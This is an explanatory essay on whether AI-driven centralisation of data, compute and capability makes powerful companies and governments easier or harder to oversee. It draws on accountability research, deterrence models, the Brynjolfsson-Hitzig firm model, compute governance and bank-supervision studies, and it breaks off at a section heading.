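# Whether AI-driven centralisation of information makes oversight of powerful actors easier or harder

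## What oversight requires and what centralisation can change

Oversight of a powerful actor, such as a company, a government or an official, means seeing what it does, understanding it, judging it against a rule and being able to impose a consequence. Overseers are the people and bodies outside the actor's control who do this, such as courts, legislatures, regulators, auditors, journalists and voters. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets one organisation gather, hold and act on far more information than before, and a few companies and governments have the strongest AI systems. A centre is a single organisation, or a small group within it, in which information, computing power and AI capability gather. People disagree about whether such a centre is easier or harder to oversee than the scattered arrangement it replaces.

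Centralising information can make oversight easier in some ways and harder in others. Suppose a government merges the payment records of thirty agencies into one system. An auditor who once had to write to thirty offices can now query one database and have an AI model read every payment instead of a sample. But one team now decides what the query returns. And if software does the work of several hundred clerks, the government loses people who might have noticed something odd and told somebody. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could leave a tiny number of people in control "with no effective oversight", but also acknowledges that AI might allow greater transparency.

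### Four steps, each of which can fail alone

According to the literature on accountability, oversight requires more than visibility. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, whose similar list consists of establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards and sanctioning. The four steps used here (see, understand, judge, impose a consequence) follow these definitions closely. Understanding is a separate step because AI affects it so directly.

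An ordinary audit shows how the steps come apart. Say a transport ministry buys road repairs and a national audit office checks the purchases.

Auditors will not see a large contract if a ministry splits it into pieces that each fall below the reporting threshold, because the file never reaches them.

Auditors can hold every contract and invoice without understanding what they show. They may miss that three rival bidders belong to one family because nobody has time to match 40,000 invoices against the company register. Seeing without understanding can even do harm. Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) reviews models in which voters can observe what politicians do, but the results are delayed or obscure. In those models, politicians have a reason to do popular things they know to be useless or damaging, and voters may be better off seeing less of what politicians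 do.

Judging fails if auditors see and understand the purchases but judge them by a bad standard. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found something like this in Chile. Auctions are a more transparent way to buy than direct contracts, but they also have more steps for an auditor to check. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions, so the audit protocol penalised buyers who had chosen the more transparent procedure. Public buyers that had been audited then held fewer auctions, competition among suppliers fell, and small, local and incumbent firms became more likely to win.

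The last step fails when an audit office publishes a correct and damning report and nothing happens, as is often the case. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and many audit chambers can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They depend on parliament to press the minister, and on the minister to press the head of the agency. Some consequence has to be possible, or the actor is merely supplying information. It need not be a fine or a prison term, since bad publicity can end a career.

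A field experiment in Mexico comes close to isolating this step. For *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative*, Lagunes (2015) worked inside the office that grants building permits in a major city. Lagunes picked a random set of new applications and told the examiners and their director that an outsider would review all the paperwork in them. A second random set, the control, got the same review without the officials' knowledge. The officials became stricter and more diligent with the applications they knew were under review, but only after the city's Buildings Secretary had received a midway report and told the staff to be more careful. The experiment covered one office in one city, and the Secretary had invited the researcher in, which the head of a thoroughly corrupt agency would be unlikely to do. Still, it is hard to explain by visibility alone why the officials changed only after the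 Secretary intervened. In later research, Lagunes called monitoring and the threat of punishment the Eye and the Whip, and observed that governments tend to invest in transparency while avoiding the risks of confronting corruption.

### Patrols and alarms

Overseers are always short of bandwidth, meaning the amount they can take in, understand and act on in a given time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can ration it when watching federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects agencies itself, whether or not anyone has complained, by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that give citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and then waits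 to hear from them.

Patrols take the overseer's time and effort, while alarms shift most of the work of monitoring to the people who raise them. Magazinnik's lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explain why alarms also suit members of Congress who want re-election. A patrol spends hours on agencies that may be doing nothing wrong, or nothing that voters mind, whereas an alarm gives members an aggrieved constituent to help and a chance to take credit for the remedy. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's point from the 1980s that members have little electoral incentive for oversight, because it takes time and effort and brings little political reward, but adds that fire-alarm cases at least make headlines. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded, optimistically, that a Congress that seems to neglect the agencies may control them well, since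 an agency that expects complaints will try not to provoke any.

Later work is less optimistic. Cameron and Gordon describe what can go wrong with relying on "sentinels", their word for people who raise alarms. People complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when one is wrongly granted, so the overseer hears about only one of these two kinds of error. A sentinel with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. If the overseer cannot easily check an alarm, the accused can dismiss it as fake. People also complain only about what they notice, which matters a great deal when the actor holds much data and the public holds little. If a secret score moves an applicant to the back of a queue, the applicant sees only a long queue and does not know to complain about the score.

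An overseer can also run both methods together, as Lagunes (2017) did in an experiment on public works in Peru, described in Kamur's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*. The experiment covered 200 districts that had received money from the Housing Ministry for projects such as roads and markets. Over fourteen months, Proética, a civil society group, and the national comptroller between them sent four letters to the local governments in a random half of the districts, telling them that the two were monitoring the works together. About two years after the first letter, works in those districts had cost roughly 15% less than in the others. The completion rate was about the same in both groups (85% with letters, 87% without), and there was no sign that officials had inflated the costs of unmonitored projects instead. The experiment cost at most $130,000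 and appears to have saved the treasury nearly $9 million.

In the Peruvian case, the monitors worked from INFObras, a single online platform where the comptroller publishes the cost and progress of public works across the country. One civil society group probably could not have followed a hundred districts without such a platform. The letters also had the backing of a state anticorruption agency. The experiment did not test Proética's letters without the comptroller's backing, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from that backing.

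### Downward and upward oversight

In both of these experiments, the people being monitored had an authority above them. The Mexican examiners answered to the Buildings Secretary, and the Peruvian mayors dealt with a national comptroller. This is downward oversight, in which a centre monitors its own subordinates, suppliers or citizens. In upward oversight, outsiders and subordinates monitor the centre. The evidence that monitoring works comes disproportionately from downward oversight, because researchers need permission to run an experiment and ministers are more willing to allow an audit of the permits office than of their own. The 15% figure from Peru is therefore not an estimate of how better data would change the conduct of a president or a chief executive.

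Downward oversight is also much older than upward oversight. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books, and the landowners swore oaths of fealty. By the early twelfth century the kingdom had centralised auditing, with accounts due twice a year. In modern usage the relationship has almost completely reversed, with authorities answering to citizens. Both practices continue, often using the same records. A ledger of all government spending lets a finance minister discipline departments, and it also lets parliament discipline the finance minister, if parliament can access and understand it.

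Political scientists have long disagreed about that proviso. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a split among scholars of delegation over whether an overseer can control someone who knows more. Some assume that bureaucrats will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision means giving it up. Others point to how much oversight legislators conduct and assume that it is sufficient. AI may widen or close the difference in knowledge, depending on who has the better AI. The capability gap is the difference between the best AI that the centre can use and the best AI that its overseers can use.

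### Data, computing power and AI capability

"Centralisation" covers the gathering of data, computing power and AI capability. Data, the records themselves, mostly affect what anyone can see. Computing power, the chips and data centres that run AI models, determines how much of that material an organisation can work through in a day, which is its bandwidth. AI capability, the quality of the best available model, affects understanding, such as whether a reader of 40,000 invoices notices that one family owns three of the bidders.

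Data, computing power and AI models need not be centralised in the same organisation. A government can merge its tax, health and benefit records while renting computers from a cloud company and models from an AI developer. That developer may have the best model but no tax records. A court order can give an overseer access to a database, but not the computers to process its contents or a model good enough to interpret them. An auditor with the best model still cannot examine files that the ministry refuses to hand over.

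Capability is probably the hardest of the three to observe from outside. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released to the public. Nobody can therefore measure the capability gap by comparing the products on sale.

### When the threat of a penalty deters

A simple condition ties the four steps to what a powerful actor has reason to do. Let p be the chance that overseers see and understand a piece of misconduct, and q the chance that a penalty follows once they have, which takes in both the judging and the consequence. Let F be the size of the penalty and G the gain from the misconduct, over and above the best lawful alternative. The threat of the penalty deters the misconduct when

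p × q × F > G.

The condition adapts a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker. In the reprint, *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in another way. If Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment in money terms, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, and the offence is worthwhile only if that sum exceeds the value of the lawful alternative. Becker's p is the overall probability that an offence ends in conviction. The condition used here splits that probability into p and q because centralisation may move the two in opposite directions.

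Suppose, for illustration, that an act of misconduct brings a gain of 6 and carries a penalty of 100. Before centralisation, overseers detect and understand one case in ten (p = 0.1), and a penalty follows in eight of ten detected cases (q = 0.8). The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, which is more than the gain, so the misconduct is not worthwhile. After centralisation, better records and AI analysis raise p to 0.4, but the centre has become so hard to confront that q falls to 0.1. The expected penalty is now 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4, so the misconduct becomes worthwhile even though overseers detect and understand four times the share of cases they did before.

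The example illustrates how the terms trade off, though it is not evidence about real cases. With F at 100 and G at 6, the product of p and q has to stay above 0.06. If p is 0.4, deterrence holds as long as q is above 0.15, so a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.2 would have been harmless. If q is 0.05, even perfect visibility is not enough. Raising the penalty above 150 would restore deterrence in the example, and Becker notes that some countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishment with a low chance of capture. But an actor strong enough to push q down to 0.1 can presumably resist a harsher penalty too. G may also rise, since a centre that controls more has more to gain from abusing that control. At the original p and q, a gain of 9 instead of 6 would be enough to make deterrence fail.

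The condition assumes indifference to risk, but someone who enjoys a gamble may offend even when the expected penalty is somewhat larger than the gain. It also treats p and q as if they varied independently, when exposure can itself make a penalty more likely. Brazil's federal government audits randomly chosen municipalities, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit cut later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20%. In their model, most of the fall in corruption comes from the perceived threat of costs other than losing an election. This fits the view that audits deter corruption when consequences are likely to follow, though the evidence again comes from a national government auditing local ones.

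### Three positions

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how centralisation affects oversight, because they expect different changes in p, q and the capability gap. Some think a centre is easier to oversee, because there are fewer places to look and AI can do much of the looking. Others think it is harder to oversee, because it can out-think its overseers, control what they see and operate with fewer people who might object. A third view is that centralisation has no fixed effect, and that the outcome depends on whether outsiders can see into the centre as well as the centre can see out.

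## Why AI lets one centre hold and use more information

All three positions assume that AI lets one organisation gather and use far more information than before. Economists once had two good reasons to think such a centre would soon reach its limits. Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge never reaches the centre, and Herbert Simon argued that people can think through very little of the information that does reach them. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI relaxes both limits.

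### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek was joining a dispute about whether a government could plan a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises had claimed that planners could not sensibly compare one use of a machine with another, because machines have no market price unless people can own and trade them. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error and revise them whenever goods piled up or ran short (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*).

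Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the data needed to plan an economy centrally are never "given" to a single mind, because separate people hold incomplete and often contradictory pieces of them. He granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it would not know which machine was standing idle, which warehouse had surplus stock or which cargo ship was about to sail half empty.

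The planners could ask everyone to send in reports, but Hayek thought the reports would leave out much of what mattered. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which restates the argument, emphasises that conditions also change from day to day, so a centre has to react quickly as well as collect information. And much local knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it cannot easily put it into words.

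Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin is lost, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

### Simon's limit on attention

Simon's starting point was a study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in the 1930s, which he recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree about the aims, yet kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. Under textbook economics, they should have compared what a little more money would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody could measure it and because one of them thought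 of a playground as a green space and the other as a place for organised play.

People do not know all their options and cannot compute all the consequences, a condition Simon called bounded rationality. They therefore search until they find an option that is good enough. They also divide decisions among specialists, who are connected by a chain of command. On this view, large organisations exist because no single person can understand enough to make all the decisions.

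More information does not remove the limit on attention, and can make it worse. Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, as Simon pointed out in a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. A new computer system therefore relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A merged database that sends a minister 10,000 alerts a day makes matters worse, but software that reads them and passes on the five that matter would help.

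Estimates of how much information a person can process are low. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by Zheng and Meister that puts the rate at about 10 bits per second, across tasks as different as typing and remembering. The figure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an older estimate of 60 bits per second for deliberate reasoning. The limit applies to auditors and judges as much as to ministers and chief executives.

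### Headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig combine Hayek's and Simon's arguments in one model and ask what happens when AI relaxes each limit. They consider "transformative" AI, which can do all the cognitive work that people can. Their model builds on the property rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. Whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in cases the contract leaves out, and this affects how much effort everyone puts in beforehand.

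One of the paper's examples is a café chain with a headquarters and several local managers. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and divide its value. Each party's share is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the group. Managers cannot team up unless headquarters joins them.

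The model compares centralised ownership, where headquarters owns every asset it is technically able to own, with decentralised ownership, where the managers own those assets. A manager's effort may yield more when headquarters directs all the cafés, because headquarters can coordinate them. But a manager who owns a café still has it if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes.

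Suppose Hayek is right that local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. Suppose also that a café is worthless to anyone without that knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the cafés, because when it works with one manager, it lacks the knowledge to run the others. Its incentive to invest is the same whoever owns the cafés, but the managers' incentives are weaker if they own nothing to fall back on. The total value is therefore higher when the managers own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion restated as a result about ownership.

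### How AI changes the result

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes local knowledge transferable. It turns paper archives and operating records into searchable data. It extracts know-how from traces that skilled people leave as they work, such as transcripts and eye movements. And it finds patterns, for example in fraud, that no person could have listed. In a recent example of collecting traces of work, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data. The report does not establish how much of the employees' skill an AI model can learn from these data.

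Once the knowledge needed to run a café can be transferred, headquarters can own both the café and that knowledge, and can gain from coordination. How much it gains depends on how much information it can process, which AI also increases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted in 2025 that models could already take in hundreds of pages at once, and in some cases a couple of thousand. Retrieval software lets a model look up only the relevant facts in a much larger store, and faster, more selective computation lowers the cost of each answer.

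With identical managers, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that centralised ownership yields more surplus, meaning total value net of the parties' costs, whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of local managers, each with one café or other bundle of assets.
- K is the number of those bundles that headquarters can process, from none up to N. It represents the bandwidth of the centre.
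- λ (lambda) is the coordination multiplier. An extra unit of a manager's effort yields λ times as much when headquarters directs that manager's café jointly with others as when it works with that café alone. It is never less than 1.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy, between 0 and 1. It is the share of an extra unit's yield, with headquarters and the manager's own café, that the manager could obtain without headquarters.

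The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives. Under centralised ownership, each of the K bundles that headquarters can process adds λ to the total, and the rest add nothing. Under decentralised ownership, each of the N bundles adds 1, and each manager's fallback adds a further α(N + 1)/(N − 1). Centralisation is therefore better if Kλ > N[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]. The fraction (N + 1)/(N − 1) reflects the weights that the Shapley value gives to working alone and to working with headquarters.

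In a chain with ten managers, each of whom could obtain a fifth of the yield alone, N = 10 and α = 0.2, so the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process only two of the ten cafés, λ has to exceed about 6.2, which means coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than six times as productive. If AI raises that number, K, to five, the threshold falls to about 2.5. If headquarters can process all ten, a coordination gain of about 24% is enough. The table also gives the thresholds for managers who could obtain 90% of the yield alone.

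| Bundles headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.1 |

The threshold depends mostly on N/K, the ratio of a centre's assets to the number it can process. A chain of 1,000 cafés whose headquarters can process 500 therefore faces nearly the same threshold as a chain of ten whose headquarters can process five. A centre that takes over more assets without adding bandwidth raises this ratio and worsens its position.

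The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation can still be the better arrangement below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. The model also assumes that λ is the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates and whichever they are, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call quite a strong assumption. They do not estimate λ or α for any real firm, so the model shows the direction of AI's effect but not whether a particular company or ministry has passed the threshold.

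### The early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by a private satellite network in 1987. By 1991 it also had a system that generated restocking orders for each store, and central managers decided what each store would stock and how much.

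These two cases fit the model closely, since headquarters obtained local knowledge and then took over local decisions. Figures for the whole retail sector are weaker evidence for it. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, while the share of spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research linking heavy spending on information technology to larger and more concentrated firms. But a rise in concentration means that big chains sell more, which can happen even if their store managers keep all their discretion.

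All of this predates transformative AI, and most of it predates today's language models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Their one example of a language model in charge of a business is Anthropic's Project Vend. In that 2025 project, a model much weaker than those now on sale made every key decision for a small online shop and failed to turn a profit.

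Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used online résumés to infer the layers of management in more than 3,100 US public firms. They found an average of ten layers, and found that firms had fewer layers after adopting AI. This decline is consistent with some theories that explain the layers by Simon's limit, under which a manager can supervise only as many people as they can process information about. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* likewise associates AI investment with more junior workers and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff.

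However, fewer layers of management do not necessarily mean more central control, because middle managers' decisions can move up to headquarters or down to the staff. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found a downward shift after firms adopted software for coordinating teams. The firms hired fewer managers for each non-manager, and their job advertisements put more emphasis on being able to work in a decentralised setting. The retail cases are better evidence for the model than the loss of management layers, because they record who made the decisions.

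### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge is hard to codify. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in many settings, and machine learning works least well on rare cases with little data. Communication delays also favour local decisions, which is why traders put their computers next to the exchange to save milliseconds and a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. Law can keep decisions separate where combining them would be more efficient, through merger control, limits on pooling personal data, and rules that require a licensed doctor or pilot to decide. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they accept that local decisions may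 work better in turbulent periods.

Another possible limit is the attention of the people at the top. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a manager who spends a fixed share of working time on each subordinate. AI can remove the routine part of that time, but a person is still needed for some decisions that are consequential and hard to reverse. If each subordinate takes 10% of the manager's time, the manager can supervise ten people. If AI can reduce this to 2% but no further, the manager can supervise at most fifty. Farach assumes this minimum time per subordinate and does not measure it. The minimum also disappears if the centre lets AI make the consequential decisions.

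In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb disputes the direction of the effect. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a franchised café does is already written in a manual. AI might therefore move knowledge from headquarters to local outlets and let the owner of one restaurant do forecasting that used to require a large company. This would raise α in the model. With K at 10, raising α from 0.2 to 0.9 lifts the threshold for λ from 1.24 to 2.1, which would reverse the result for a chain with modest gains from coordination.

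Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow outwards, but argue that centralisation still wins where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb's case also depends on AI spreading widely, as personal computers and the internet did, and Goldfarb objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise. Use of AI has spread very fast, but wide use does not show how much users' capabilities differ, because a restaurant owner with last year's model and a headquarters with an unreleased one both count as users.

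### A model without an overseer

The model measures success by the surplus that headquarters and the managers produce. It includes no auditor, court or voter, and does not count harm to anyone outside the firm. A centre that is efficient in this sense could be either easy or hard to oversee. In the model, the parties also choose the ownership regime together, which fits a franchise better than a government that can order its agencies to hand over their records.

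In Fernández Salguero's simulation of a 150-sector economy, a central planner outperformed two markets, with an average welfare loss of about 0.10 against 0.27 for the better market. But the planner could use a full table of which industries need which inputs, and the firms in the markets could not. The simulation also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not establish that planning is superior. It also cannot show how a real planner with that much information would behave.

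Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political result will depend less on centralisation itself than on "how power is made accountable". They name two ways economic concentration can become political power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems select and summarise the news can influence what the public hears.

They also expect people to lose bargaining power as control moves to the centre. In the café example, a manager who owns the café and alone knows its customers can refuse an instruction, and headquarters will lose money if the two fall out. Once headquarters owns the café and knows its customers, it can replace the manager at little cost.

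## The case that a centre is easier to oversee

Two independent arguments support the view that a centre is easier to oversee. The first is that if the most powerful AI depends on a few large sites, inspectors know where to look. The second is that if AI can read records as fast as an organisation produces them, overseers no longer have to pick out the few they have time to read. Both are mainly reasons to think that centralisation raises p, the chance that overseers see and understand misconduct.

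### Computing power as a chokepoint

The best-developed argument about places concerns computing power, or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare it with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and governments have little except the law to prevent this. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

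Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable, including that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that may cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need planning permission and a large supply of power. They cite an estimate that there were only around 140 data centres in the largest class in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

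Finally, very few firms supply advanced AI chips. TSMC makes the large majority of them and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Inspectors could also leave almost all other computing alone, because data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

If this is right, a company or government cannot easily build the strongest AI in secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and developers report large training runs, and that an international registry track chips. A regulator could also punish offenders by cutting off their supply of compute, whereas audit offices often have no way to impose a penalty. In a more ambitious version, each chip would carry a digital licence that the regulator has to renew. Sastry and colleagues call this built-in enforcement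 highly speculative, and warn that whoever controls a remote off switch could abuse it.

Finding a data centre is only the first of the four steps of oversight, however. A satellite image shows the building but not which models run inside it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that learning this would require the owners to monitor and report how customers use the centre's computers, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

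### How well the argument has lasted

AI hardware remains physically concentrated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development, and finds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. A handful of factories still make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips at the factory than to find those already sold.

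However, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable model trained in two years on the same type of chip, for the same length of time, would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. An inspector would almost certainly find a cluster of 11,000 chips but probably never one of 28.

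Sastry and colleagues anticipated this, and replied that although a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, the frontier gets more expensive. As long as extra compute keeps producing better models, the best models will come from the few developers with the largest data centres. This does little to address Barnett's concern that a particular dangerous capability will end up in everyone's hands. It better answers the worry about a powerful centre, because an organisation that wants to stay ahead still needs conspicuous data centres.

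*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) disputes the premise that scale will continue to give an advantage. In its model, returns to scale diminish until actors with much less money and compute have easy access to frontier capabilities. Limits on total compute might then fail to stop those capabilities from spreading everywhere. There would be very many places to inspect, but the capability gap would also shrink, so there would be less centralisation to worry about.

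Training is only part of what a developer does with its chips, which is a more awkward problem for overseers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer can change what a finished model can do without further training, by giving it more computation when it answers (inference scaling). Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers are converging on the view that thresholds for training compute are still useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

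Such thresholds are of limited use for overseeing a company that uses its own model internally. The company might report one large training run, then use the model for a year on lobbying, trading or research into its successor without crossing the threshold again. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But the inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

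Even counting chips is harder than the four properties suggest. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that US export controls apply to the sale of a chip and do not verify where it ends up. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Smuggling is stronger evidence against the claim that governments can find every chip than against the claim that they can find the biggest clusters, because 100,000 chips at one address are harder to hide than chips in freight.

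Regulators also risk watching compute merely because they can. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules based on compute persist because they fit existing export controls, which use numerical thresholds and shipment licences. In its account, policymakers went from claiming that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research to claiming that it is a proxy for weaponisation risk, which does not follow. The Chilean auditors made a similar mistake when they penalised auctions for having more steps to check.

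### Are a few large banks easier to supervise?

Governments have regulated computing power for only a few years, so there is little experience to judge by. Banking offers much more, and economists have long disagreed about how concentration affects oversight there. Some argue that a few banks are much easier to supervise than many, so countries with concentrated banking systems should have fewer crises. Others reply that large banks are more complex and therefore harder to monitor, and that they take more risks if they expect to be rescued.

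Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, tested both views using data from 69 countries between 1980 and 1997, which included 47 systemic crises. They measured concentration as the share of banking assets held by a country's three largest banks, which averaged 72%. A crisis counted as systemic if, for example, the government froze deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent more than 2% of national income on rescues. They estimated how the probability of a crisis varied with concentration, allowing for economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions.

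Concentrated systems had fewer crises. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the yearly probability of a crisis, which averaged only about 4%. The result held across different definitions of a crisis and different sets of countries, and Beck and colleagues never found that concentration made crises more likely.

That result seems to support the argument about places, but easier supervision is only one possible explanation. Large banks might also be safer because they spread their loans more widely. To tell these explanations apart, Beck and colleagues added rough measures of each to the model. If concentration matters only because it makes banks easier to monitor, its effect should disappear once the model includes a good measure of how easy they are to monitor.

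| Measure added | What it stands for | Coefficient on concentration | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −1.95 | Yes |
| Average bank size | Diversification | −1.51 | No |
| Size of the economy | Diversification | −1.38 | No |
| Number of banks | Ease of monitoring | −2.23 | No |
| Number of banks and limits on their activities | Ease of monitoring | −2.11 | Yes |
| Main owner's share of the bank's cash flow | Ease of monitoring | −3.58 | Yes |

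The measures of diversification weakened the effect, but those of monitoring did not. With the number of banks alone, the estimate became less precise, in a smaller sample. Beck and colleagues concluded that concentrated systems seem to be safer partly because their banks are larger and better diversified, and found no support for the idea that they are easier to monitor. Countries whose supervisors had greater formal powers did not have fewer crises either.

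This is weaker evidence against easier monitoring than it may seem. The number of banks in a country is a crude measure of how hard they are to supervise, and Beck and colleagues call their findings about mechanisms exploratory. The data also end a decade before the 2008 financial crisis. Stability is only a partial measure of oversight, because a banking system can avoid crises while its banks mistreat customers or launder money. Still, the study shows that the stability of concentrated banking systems is not enough to conclude that they are well supervised.

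*The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) used records of supervisors' working hours and found that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more hours on larger banks, but the hours rise less than proportionally with size. If, for illustration, hours grew with size to the power of 0.7, a bank ten times as large would take about five times the hours. Supervisors could then do the same job in about half the time if ten equal banks merged into one.

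More supervision also appears to make banks less risky. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower ratios of bad loans, and a 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile. So a shorter list of firms to oversee can save overseers time that they can put to good use.

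But supervisors may have to take that time from somewhere else. Eisenbach (2016) reports that when trouble strikes and hours run short, supervisors spend less time on small banks and the same amount on large ones. After 2008 the Federal Reserve shifted staff towards the largest banks, and Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimate that this increased risk on average across all banks. An overseer who concentrates on the centre watches everyone else less closely. That may be justified if the centre can do far more harm than the others, but a short list reduces the work of oversight only when overseers can safely neglect what is not on it.

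### If those on the list capture the inspector

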